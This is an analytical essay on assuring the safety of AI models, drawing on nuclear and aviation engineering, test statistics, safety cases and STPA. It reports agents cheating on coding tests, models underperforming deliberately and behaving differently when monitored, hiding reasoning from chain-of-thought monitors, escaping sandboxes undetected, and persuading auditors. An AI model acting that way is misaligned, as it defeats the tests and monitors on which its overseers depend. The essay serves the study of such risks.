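Many engineers would say that a language model calculates likely continuations of text, and that calling the result a decision only causes confusion. Adelard warns against "misattribution of cognition and intelligence". Language models write fluently, so people assume the models understand the subject as a human expert would. Operators may then trust wrong answers, or managers may use the model for work that nobody has assessed it for. Either mistake could be dangerous in a nuclear plant.

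The FAA has a principle called "Avoid Personification", under which engineers should treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". It gives two main reasons. First, when automation takes over a pilot's task, responsibility moves to the people who designed the system, and talk of an AI that decides things can hide this. Second, pilots need to know how their equipment behaves when it goes wrong, and software doesn't go wrong the way people do, nor can a pilot reason or negotiate with it. So the FAA accepts that AI can perform autopilot functions but not that it can be a copilot. The agency repeated the advice in its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), where it also told the industry to avoid the words "teaming" and "assistant".

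These are good reasons not to treat software as a colleague, but weaker reasons to stop using the word "goal" to describe how it functions. The FAA's roadmap defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or "decisions" for objectives that people have set. Adelard's engineers also write of AI systems that achieve their goals in ways nobody anticipated, and that may plan a sequence of actions whose first steps look like a failure. Both organisations evidently find it hard to describe this behaviour without mentioning goals.

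The warning about responsibility deserves more weight, because a company whose agent broke into a computer might try to avoid blame by saying that the agent decided to do it. Under the functional definition, that would not settle who is responsible, since a thermostat also makes decisions and nobody holds it responsible for frozen pipes. Some critics go further and argue that people have delegated whatever judgement a model exercises. That argument concerns where safety belongs, not what "decision" means.

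### Does a goal-directed description predict anything?

Defenders of the word can reply that describing a machine by its goals is often the best way to predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, and his standard example was a chess computer. An opponent can't trace the program's calculations but can plan by assuming that it will make good moves towards winning, and this assumption is useful whether or not the computer wants anything.

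The strength of this reply depends on how accurate the predictions are. Vaid designed the experiments to study social influence, but some of the results also allow a rough comparison between two descriptions of the same agents: that an agent selects whatever gets its work accepted, and that it continues the patterns in front of it. The second is closer to the engineers' account.

| What Vaid did | Prediction if agents select what gets accepted | Prediction if agents continue visible patterns | Result |
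|---|---|---|---|
| Told lone agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, with no examples to copy | More cheating | No change | 30 of 68 cheated, against 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence |
| Showed agents six teammates whose honest code had failed | More cheating | No change, or less cheating | 14% cheated, against 0% with an empty record |
| Added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the cheater was penalised | Much less copying | Little change | Copying fell from 96% to 68% |
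| Showed agents a cheat with the label "rejected" | Little copying | A lot of copying | Most agents copied it |

The first two results favour the goal-directed description. The agents had no cheat to imitate, and in the second case they had six honest examples, yet cheating became more common. The rejected cheats count against that description, and the audit result falls somewhere in between.

Vaid similarly considers whether an accepted cheat acts as permission or simply shows agents a method that works. Agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning, but Vaid gives this little weight because such reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behaviour. Vaid also looked inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, for a signal that cheating was permitted. On a scale where 1 meant the model had been told it could cheat, the signal averaged 0.49 when the cheat had an "accepted"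 label and 0.35 when it had none. The margins of error overlap, so this only weakly supports the permission explanation.

Describing the agents as pursuing a goal is useful only if someone names the goal beforehand and uses it to predict what a given model will do in a new situation, because anyone can find a goal that fits results already in. For example, someone could explain why agents copy a rejected cheat by changing the proposed goal to passing the visible tests, since the cheat still shows how to pass them. But a goal that fits one model may be wrong for another. Claude Opus 5.5 faced the same tests and the same record and never cheated.

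The goal can also be short-lived. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, although the new record was empty. The figure was 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first, the rate after an accepted cheat was 39%. The tendency seems to have depended mostly on the conversation, and there is little sign here of the lasting goals in Bostrom's argument. It is more accurate, and more useful to a safety engineer, to say that gpt-5.6-luna tends to select code that passes once it has learned that passing is what counts than to call it a cheat.

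At the company with the invoice agent, an analyst who thinks of the agent as a text predictor has no particular reason to imagine it asking a supplier to split a £14,000 invoice in two. If the analyst instead asks which available actions would get the invoice paid soonest, they will quickly think of this one, and the company can block it. But the accounts clerk is better off following the FAA's advice, because a clerk who thinks of the agent as a colleague may accept its explanation for a changed account number instead of phoning the supplier.

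## Whether engineering evidence can show that a model is safe

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in tests. A passing result would have been harder to interpret, because testers see how a model behaves only in the situations they set up, and users will put it in situations the testers did not try.

Engineers have the same problem with flight computers and reactor shutdown systems, so they combine tests with other evidence. They call this work assurance, which means giving people good reason to be confident that a system is safe. There are five reasons to doubt that conventional assurance carries over to trained models:

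- Nobody can write a complete specification of what the model should do.
- Nobody can trace the designers' intentions into the model's behaviour.
- The model's failures may not be independent of one another.
- The tests may not represent real use.
- The model may act differently when it recognises a test.

Adelard concludes in its March 2026 report for the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation that it is "currently infeasible" for an AI component to match the reliability of conventional software. Its engineers still think nuclear operators could justify using AI for some jobs. So even if the doubts about models are correct, a system containing one may still be safe.

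### No complete specification

Engineers show that ordinary software is correct by comparing its behaviour with a specification that covers every input. Adelard points out that people mostly use AI where no such specification exists. A developer might require a program to find the people in an image, but nobody can list every arrangement of pixels that shows a person. Anyone who could would probably write a conventional program instead. Without a complete specification, engineers can't list every possible failure either.

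This is true, but a company can enforce a few safety rules without specifying everything the model should do, as with the invoice agent. Conventional specifications have gaps too, as the Mars lander's did.

Engineers can also state which errors matter most. Adelard's example is a program that looks for defects in a structure. Its owners may require better performance on large defects than on small ones, and may accept more false alarms to miss fewer defects.

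The lack of a specification is a bigger problem for a general-purpose model. Bloomfield and Rushby divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that the requirements address the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, verify that it works that way, and assemble the evidence into an overall case.

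Machine learning makes it hard to specify and verify how a system works. The developer of a general-purpose model also has trouble with the steps before specification, because it doesn't know whether a customer is building a homework helper or a hospital triage system. Bloomfield and Rushby would leave those steps to the customer's engineers. They also want developers to work through some representative applications in detail, because worst-case scenarios alone give little idea of whether an assurance method is adequate.

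### Design intent and behaviour

A reviewer of conventional software can find the lines of code that implement a requirement and work out what would happen if they were wrong. Adelard finds that trained models lack this link between requirement and implementation. A training process that nobody can follow in detail comes between the requirement and the finished model.

The UK nuclear industry expects two kinds of evidence for a computer-based system, and both are weaker when the system is a machine-learning model. The first is "production excellence", which means that the builders followed good practice from specification to commissioning. Good practice is valuable because each stage of development catches faults from earlier stages, but this is unlikely to work for most machine-learning models. The second is a set of checks by independent assessors. They can prove that the code which runs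 a model won't crash, but they can't work out from this what the model will output. To find that out, they have to feed it inputs and look at the results, which is known as black-box testing.

Models are also harder to repair. A developer who finds a bad output has to change the data or the training, can't predict the effect, and may introduce errors on inputs that the model used to handle correctly. Even reordering the training data can significantly alter the model. Adelard therefore expects developers to repeat all their tests after any such change.

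This is the best supported of the five doubts, although it applies mainly to large neural networks. An engineer can read a small decision tree, and researchers are trying to make bigger models easier to explain. But for now, engineers have to rely mostly on testing to assure the safety of a large model.

### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose testers run n independent trials that represent real use and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

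After 30,000 trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The same formula works for hours of operation. Testers would need 3 billion failure-free hours to show a rate below one in a billion per hour, the usual target for the worst failures in aviation. A thousand copies running day and night would take about 342 years to complete those hours.

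The electronics standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. Each is a range of failure rates for a safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. Engineers choose a level by estimating how much the function has to reduce the risk. The standard has one scale for functions needed no more than once a year, and another for functions in frequent or constant use. The table adds the amount of failure-free testing needed to show that a function meets the highest failure rate in each range.

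| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failure each time | Failure-free trials | Frequently or constantly needed: dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
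| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

A bound of 1 in 10,000 is therefore just enough for level 4 on the first scale. Thirty thousand trials are feasible for software, but in most applications, according to Adelard, a person has to define the right answer for each trial or judge the model's output. At two minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of work.

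A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so testers would need about 47,000 trials to bring it back to 1 in 10,000. If the developer retrains the model to fix the failure, the earlier trials no longer count, because they tested a different model.

Nobody tests conventional flight software for 3 billion hours either. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that its assurance depends on a strong understanding of how the software works, and that engineers combine tests with reviews and analysis of the code. IEC 61508 links the software levels to development methods as well as test results. The statistics alone therefore give no reason to treat a model differently from an autopilot. But the autopilot's engineers have plenty of other evidence, much more than the model's developers have.

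### Independent trials and identical copies

The 3/n formula assumes independent trials. It works even for a program that always gives the same output for the same input, as long as testers draw the inputs at random from real use. Adelard considers it practical to treat an AI component's failures as random, because nobody can say exactly which inputs will cause them.

Testers lose this advantage when they reword a small set of scenarios many times. They might write 300 scenarios and reword each one 100 times to get 30,000 trials. If all versions of a scenario pass or fail together, they have only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100.

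Adelard's own concern about independence is that identical copies of a model may fail together. A nuclear site could replace one large vehicle with several small autonomous ones so that a single crash would do less damage, but that benefit may disappear if one flaw makes them all crash. Two independent safety devices that each fail 1 time in 1,000 will both fail about 1 time in a million. If the devices are copies of the same model and receive the same input, they may both fail as often as 1 time in 1,000.

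Developers can train slightly different versions, but they can't predict how the differences will affect failures, and they have to test each version separately. If the training data are wrong, all the versions may share the error. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse components improve reliability, but find it very difficult to say by how much. Agents that work together can also influence each other, as they did in Vaid's experiments on cheating. So testers can't safely assume that different copies fail independently, but they can get independent trials if they choose their inputs carefully.

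### Tests that don't represent use

Developers often split one collection of data into a training set and a test set, so a flaw in the collection ends up in both. Adelard describes a program trained to find anomalies in X-rays. If most of the positive images came from one hospital, the program might learn to recognise the hospital's name on the image. It could then do well on test images from the same collection but badly on images from elsewhere.

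Engineers usually save effort by testing near boundaries. If an ordinary program sends invoices over £10,000 to the clerk, they would test it with £9,999, £10,000 and £10,001. They would then have good reason to expect it to treat £12,000 and £15,000 the same way. AI components can go wrong far from any obvious boundary, so a few well-chosen tests prove much less about them than about an ordinary program.

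The conditions of use also change over time, as when sensors wear out or a supplier redesigns its invoices. The most important situations may be the rarest. A plant's records, for example, will contain few serious faults. Developers can add extra examples of leaks, or simulate them, but even a detailed simulation leaves things out.

Companies can deal with part of this problem. The owner of the invoice agent could let it process real invoices for three months without paying anyone, and compare its choices with the clerk's. If it handled 10,000 invoices without an unsafe choice, the upper bound on its rate of unsafe choices in ordinary work would be about 3 in 10,000. The test would provide little evidence about fraud, because only a handful of the invoices might be fraudulent.

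### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. Programmers wrote that software on purpose, and investigators could look for it. A trained model might also behave differently in tests, but without anyone having intended it or being able to find the cause in its parameters.

Test invoices might come from suppliers with invented names, be for round amounts, and all arrive within the same minute. If training had rewarded extra caution on inputs like these, the agent would be more careful in tests than in real use, even if it had no intent to deceive.

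Suppose the agent passes all 30,000 trials but recognises 90% of them as tests. In the worst case, those 27,000 trials give no information about its behaviour in use. The other 3,000 give a bound of 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, instead of 1 in 10,000. The testers would need 300,000 trials to make up the difference. If the agent recognised 99% of the trials, only 300 would count, and the bound would be 1 in 100.

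This calculation may be too pessimistic, because an agent can recognise a test and still behave as usual. It may also be too optimistic, because a staged fraud is probably easier to recognise than a routine invoice, so the 3,000 unrecognised trials might include hardly any frauds. Testers also don't know what share of the trials the agent recognised.

Public evidence on whether models behave differently when tested is still thin. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), says that some models could deliberately underperform when prompted to. There was no evidence then that models did this spontaneously. More recently, the institute found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether they are monitored, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news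 report. These findings make it reasonable to worry that models recognise tests, but testers can't use them to work out how many trials to discount.

One way to estimate the number is to read the model's chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they answer. For example, a model might write that an invoice looks fake. This method depends on monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

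Monitorability seems to be getting worse. The institute's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than expected. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. They are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. AISI tested this with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use.

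OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well models reason without writing anything down, and how well they control what they write. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but they expect the trend to continue, with more intelligent models being harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

A developer that can't estimate how often its model recognises tests shouldn't claim a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 based only on 30,000 trials. The developer would need another reason to think the model behaves the same way in use as in tests.

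### Limiting and guarding the model

Engineers can reasonably reply that they don't always need a reliable model. Adelard lists three claims that could justify using a model: the system can tolerate the model's failures, other parts of the system prevent those failures from causing harm, or the model removes more serious risks than it introduces. Whichever claim they use, UK nuclear operators must also reduce risk to a level "as low as is reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

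The most dependable way to tolerate a model's failures is to limit its outputs. For example, an engineer can let a model adjust the flow through a valve that physically can't open beyond a set point. If every position up to that point is safe, the model's errors can't cause a hazard, even if it recognises every test. A random number generator would be just as safe there, so the operator still has to show that the model is useful, which usually takes far less evidence than a safety claim.

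Showing that a model is safe gets harder as the model gains more freedom and its possible actions become too many to list. Adelard recommends developing assurance methods for AI that gives information or advice, or has limited control, before trying full autonomy.

When engineers can't limit the outputs enough, they can add a guard, a separate component that checks each command and blocks unsafe ones. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes that engineers treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside. This works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, conventional software may be able to check an AI-generated design that it could never have produced.

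Guards can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to support a safety claim. Suppose a model gives an unsafe command in 1 of 1,000 tasks, and the guard misses 1 in 1,000 unsafe commands. If the failures are independent, an unsafe command gets through once in a million tasks. A few thousand trials of each component could then support a claim that would take 3 million trials of the whole system.

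Independence is a risky assumption if the model selects commands because they get past the guard. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted environments) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models escaped the weakest sandboxes undetected more often than earlier ones, but that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The results show that a guard's success rate against accidental errors may not apply to a model that is trying to get around it. Because the models were told to escape, the tests didn't measure how often they would try in normal use.

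A guard is more convincing if its reliability doesn't depend on how clever the command is. The bank's list of approved accounts is one such guard, because no payment order can add an account to it, however the order is worded. By contrast, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one advanced model reviews the actions and written reasoning of another. The reviewing model then needs assurance too.

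Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their approach gets harder as AI performs more of a system's functions. In a self-driving car, AI may provide only the perception, and engineers can assure most of the rest by traditional means. An agent that does any job a person does at a computer has no clear standard of correctness. Its capabilities may also cause harm even when nothing fails, as in Case D, where a person asks a model for help with a weapon.

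Even so, they call aligning opaque models "an intractable problem" and would rather develop better external checks. These may include AI checkers, which should be demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. But if a checker is also an opaque model, its developers have to show that it is more reliable mostly through tests, which have the same statistical limits. The systems approach is therefore strong where a simple device can enforce the important constraints, but much weaker where only another model can judge the output.

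### Adapting the standards

Standards writers have begun to fit AI into the existing framework. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, groups AI technologies by how well existing safety standards apply to them. Engineers can use the standards as they are for the first group and with additional methods for the second, but nobody yet knows a suitable set of methods for the third. The report also considers how much a system relies on its AI, since a model that performs a safety function needs more evidence than one that engineers used as a design aid.

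ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It builds on two standards, one for malfunctions and the other for systems that perform inadequately even when nothing is broken. Car makers have to derive safety requirements for the AI component, justify their data, and keep checking performance after the car is on the road.

Both documents help most when a system has a specific task, such as detecting pedestrians. Even with them, a claim at level 2 for a function in constant use still needs 3 million failure-free hours or equally good evidence. Adelard also warns that good practice for AI may go out of date very quickly, and that following it may prove little when developers can't trace a model's behaviour to its design.

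### Safety cases in the two traditions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed. Since 2024, researchers have outlined safety cases for the most advanced AI models. Joshua Clymer and colleagues published an influential framework, as did Marie Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at AISI later developed the approach.

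Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise this work from a safety assurance viewpoint. They note that Clymer's and Buhl's groups justify using safety cases partly by the record of safety cases in other industries. That justification fails if the AI versions leave out the methods that produced the record. The table lists the main differences as Feakins and colleagues see them.

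| | Safety assurance | Safety cases for advanced models |
|---|---|---|
| When the work is done | From the start of development until the system is retired | Mostly when the developer is deciding whether to deploy |
| Harms considered | Whatever the hazard analysis identifies, including injury and damage to property | Mainly catastrophes |
| Main evidence | Design decisions, risk controls, tests and experience in use | Tests of the model's capabilities and of its safeguards |
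| What counts as success | Risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and someone accountable accepts what remains | The model can't cause a catastrophe in this deployment, or safeguards would stop it |

Their main objection is about timing. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A developer that only tests a finished model has skipped most of the work of making it safe, even if the tests find nothing wrong. Clymer's group said developers could adapt its framework to decisions about continuing training, but the group focused on deployment.

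Feakins and colleagues also object to limiting the hazards to catastrophes, which Clymer's group defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when its consequences reach that size. Under Guide 51 it doesn't have to, because a hazard is a potential source of harm of any size. The benefits model in Case B, for example, could ruin many families without coming near the threshold. A developer may reasonably write a safety case about catastrophes alone, but shouldn't then describe the model simply as safe.

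Some of the criticism is about reasoning. In a template by Arthur Goemans and colleagues, evidence directly supports a claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Feakins and colleagues want an explicit argument linking the evidence to the claim. Anyone using the template would then have to explain why a model that failed a set of hacking tests would also fail with better tools, or why it wasn't underperforming in the tests.

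The criticism is right on all these points, but it is weaker on what would count as proof, because developers cannot predict a model's behaviour from its design. An engineer can calculate how a thicker fan blade will affect a jet engine, but a developer that filters information about weapons out of the training data has to test the model to find out how much of that information the model can still produce. A record of careful decisions like these is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an aircraft.

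The worked example by Feakins and colleagues has the same difficulty. To argue that a model won't lead to a catastrophe, they consider two dangers: that it only appears to share its developers' aims, and that it helps someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. For each danger they call for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This structure is more complete, but its evidence comes from existing AI research. For instance, they cite a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research found could reduce scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But these figures come from tests, and the remaining risk in use could be larger if the model recognised that it was being tested.

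The two sides also need to agree on what risk is tolerable. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has any chance of causing human extinction, the severity appears to be infinite. They suggest using the ALARP principle, which allows an owner to stop when further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The principle doesn't fully solve the problem, because no precaution is disproportionate to an infinite harm. Somebody still has to decide what probability of catastrophe is tolerable, which Bloomfield and Rushby regard as a social and political question.

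Bloomfield and Rushby ask anyone writing a safety case to include "defeaters", which are explicit statements of doubt about any part of the argument, and to refute each one or accept it as a residual risk. This practice is useful in either tradition. "The model recognised these tests" would be a defeater for almost every safety case that relies on a model's behaviour. The writer might answer it with evidence from unannounced trials on real work, or by relying on a physical limit that holds however the model behaves.

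AI developers are starting to move towards the engineers' position. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This brings safety cases into development, as Feakins and colleagues wanted. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. One difficulty is that OpenAI calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases, while its own researchers expect one of the main ways of monitoring models to become less effective.

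## Whether safety belongs to the model or to the system in use

A safety case covers a stated use in a stated setting, but a model in training has no users or setting yet. OpenAI's plan to document the safety of training runs therefore requires judging whether a model is safe or dangerous before knowing how people will use it, which several critics say is impossible.

### The claim that safety is not a model property

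In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to open a document, and an honest project manager could send the same words. The harm is in the linked page, which the model is not given when it writes the email, so a developer could prevent its model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing any emails.

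Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of the questions an attacker would ask are about ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped one. They conclude that most defences against misuse, like email scanners, belong outside the model. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveal more about the user's purpose than any single request.

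The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think its argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. They also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

The phishing example depends on the model seeing only a small part of the scheme. An agent that builds the web page, writes the email and sends it has access to all the evidence, and its developer can train it to refuse. The argument is therefore weaker for agents, but it still holds for skilled attackers, who could divide the work between separate conversations.

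Readers of AI Snake Oil found a bigger gap in the essay's argument. One commented that Narayanan and Kapoor had confused "not enough to ensure safety" with "cannot pose a safety issue". The phishing example shows that a well-behaved model can still contribute to harm, which doesn't mean that bad behavior by a model is harmless. Another asked about a model that does something malicious without being asked. The argument doesn't cover that possibility, which is the decision view's main concern.

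Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, extends the argument well beyond misuse in a response to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts. The report's glossary defines safety as avoiding harmful outputs, and a system as one or more models plus components such as content filters. That definition of a system leaves out the people who use it. Dobbe objects that this confuses a model's reliability with safety, a mistake Leveson warned against. For example, weather models are sometimes wrong, but aviation can use them safely because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

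Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because people can state safety requirements only for a particular setting. He prefers simpler models for safety-critical work. But if claims about a model's safety are meaningless without a setting, so is the claim that general-purpose models are fundamentally unsafe, which Dobbe accepts "in some ways". He may mean that nobody can analyse the hazards of every setting such a model will reach. That worry is sensible, but it is also a reason to learn as much as possible about the model beforehand.

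### Evidence from industrial disasters

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart, Stuart Geiger and Abigail Jacobs support their argument with past accidents. When Boeing added a subsystem to the 737 MAX, it told regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence that it was safe. The MAX version had important differences, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. A company could make the same mistake with an AI model if it relies on the developer's test results.

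They also describe a US health-care model that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had lower past costs for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not foresee that using costs as the measure would cause it.

These cases are good evidence that organisations overlook or ignore risks, but weaker evidence against examining components. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. Studies of the seal had shown some people at NASA and its contractors that this could happen, but the organisation failed to act on what they knew. An auditor could likewise have found the flaw in the health-care model by comparing its scores with patients' actual health.

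Kroll and colleagues accept that tests of models are necessary but deny that they establish safety. They go further and reject questions about risk "from AI" and from hypothetical future inventions as a distraction. But Case C is based on a real incident, in which agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Singhal's argument about "rogue" models

When a model does something its developer prohibited, people often say it has gone rogue. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026), a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, argues that this wording hides the people responsible. Singhal borrows the sociologist Bruno Latour's idea of delegation. An engineer can delegate the task of slowing drivers to a speed bump, which works when the engineer is absent. In Singhal's account, a trained model also carries out the judgement of absent people.

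The argument rests on three premises:

- A model's judgement comes mainly from the people who produced its data, ranked its outputs and wrote its rules. People also set the thresholds that decide which safeguards surround it.
- These people delegated their judgement to the model, so a failure of that judgement is theirs too.
- A model goes rogue only by crossing a line that people drew, and a different policy might have permitted the same behaviour.

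Singhal concludes that blaming the model misdirects investigators. The developer adds a safeguard or revises a rule, and the record omits the people whose decisions led to the failure.

A model's behaviour has human causes, but "delegation" suggests that somebody handed the model its judgement. Some of Singhal's own evidence points against this. Researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on a narrow set of insecure computer code. On unrelated questions, the model then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. Nobody handed over that opinion by writing insecure code. Singhal concedes that training transforms what goes into it and sometimes produces behaviour that no contributor anticipated, a problem that speed bumps do not have.

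However, Singhal's conclusion about responsibility can stand without the idea of delegation. A dog's owner is responsible for a bite they never wanted, because they chose to keep the dog and could have restrained it. A developer that trains and releases a model is in a similar position.

Whether behaviour counts as rogue depends on limits that people set, but the behaviour itself is a fact about the agent, just as a car's speed is a fact about the car regardless of the speed limit. If an agent breaks into a company's computers, the company suffers the same intrusion whatever the developer's policy allowed. Investigators also need to know how readily the model would break in again, because other customers are running copies of it.

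It is harder to establish whether the word "rogue" obscures the role of the people involved. Singhal notes that California's definition of a critical safety incident includes some kinds of deception by a model and doesn't mention whoever prompted or deployed it. But the same law puts duties on developers. Singhal advises that incident reports should cover who made the decisions as well as what the model did, which is sound on any of the three views.

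There also has to be a limit to who is held responsible for a failure. Very many people wrote the text in a model's training data, and hardly any of them could have prevented a failure. Singhal would hold people responsible according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. In practice, that mostly means the developer and the company that deployed the model.

### Reasons to examine the model itself

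Safety may belong to the whole system while a tendency to exceed permissions, or the ability to help design a weapon, belongs to the model. Similarly, whether a drum of solvent starts a fire depends on the warehouse, but the solvent is flammable wherever it is, and the supplier prints a warning on the drum. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, takes a compatible position. It argues that some safety measures work best at the model level and others at the system level, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

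A model's tendencies are less fixed than a material's flammability. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence in the instructions greatly changed how often agents cheated. A warning label for a model would therefore have to state the test conditions. Even so, there are four good reasons to examine models directly.

**One model serves many uses.** Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that users can rarely detect dangerous properties that a model acquired in training. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million tasks. A company that gives it 1,000 tasks a day will see this about once every three years and may take it for a one-off. If a million companies use the model this way, it will happen about 1,000 times a day, but only someone who can see the incidents at all of them will notice the pattern.

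A flaw in a model reaches all its users at once. Singhal contrasts this with most institutions, where one person can catch another's mistake. A correction to the model can also reach every customer who uses it through the developer's service, while a better procedure in one warehouse protects only that warehouse.

**Nobody can recall released weights.** Once a developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can keep a copy, retrain it to remove its refusals and run it where the developer can't monitor requests. The developer therefore has to judge the danger before release, without knowing what systems people will build. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the right measure is the risk a model adds to what people can already do. They and other researchers found that open models added little risk when used to find software flaws automatically, but a lot when used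 to make sexual images of people without their consent. The finding about software flaws dates from 2024 or earlier, before agents were breaking into companies by themselves.

**Some risks arise before there is a product.** Deception may emerge during training, and a developer may use a model internally for months before selling it. Product rules don't cover that period. But a model used inside a company is already part of a system that includes supervisors, permissions and managers. This is a reason to examine how the developer operates, as well as the model.

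The system view fits Case A, the warehouse robot, because slower robots and separate walkways protect workers whatever model the robots use. It also fits Case B, because people wrongly refused benefits need a working appeal, though an auditor could find many of the errors by running the model on past applications. Both approaches are needed in Case C. Tighter network controls might have stopped that break-in, but the model's other users can learn of the risk only from tests of the model.

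In Case D, the answer depends on the request and on whether the model's refusals are still in place. If the request looks like ordinary biology, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the model can't detect the attack, and other people have to stop it at a later step. If the user openly asks for a weapon, the model's refusal is useful. If the user has downloaded the weights and removed the refusals, the information the model can provide matters most.

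### Hazard analysis applied to loss of control

Some researchers have tried to combine the two approaches by treating an AI model as one controller in an STPA diagram. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to AI systems with narrower tasks. More recent studies apply it to loss of control, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

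Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analysed a published scenario in which an AI company uses an agent for research and worries that it might leak secret code. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this scenario, with automated monitors and a human auditor. Mylius found several further ways for the safeguards to fail:

- Staff detect a leak but delay the shutdown, because they are under pressure to finish the research and lack the authority to overrule its managers.
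- The agent persuades the auditor that a suspicious piece of work is harmless.
- A command to erase the agent's memory doesn't fully work, and nobody checks.

A test of the model might show that it is persuasive, but not that the company has given it a way to reach the auditor. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could find these problems, and the earlier safety case was never meant to be complete, so comparing the two doesn't measure how much STPA adds. Mylius recommends a trial on a real system, with information from its developer.

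*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) addresses a more general problem. It lists what could go wrong with each part of the simplest arrangement, a person controlling a process that contains an AI. The person may react too slowly, or be unwilling to switch off a system that the business depends on. The person may also have a wrong process model, perhaps because the AI behaved well in tests while pursuing a different aim.

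Their list includes an AI that obeys commands only when they suit its own goals, and one that disobeys because the command itself would create a hazard, so disobedience isn't always the dangerous outcome. The decision view therefore fits into an STPA diagram, but only as an entry on a list. STPA can prompt an analyst to ask whether a model might have different goals, but somebody has to examine a particular model to find out whether it does.

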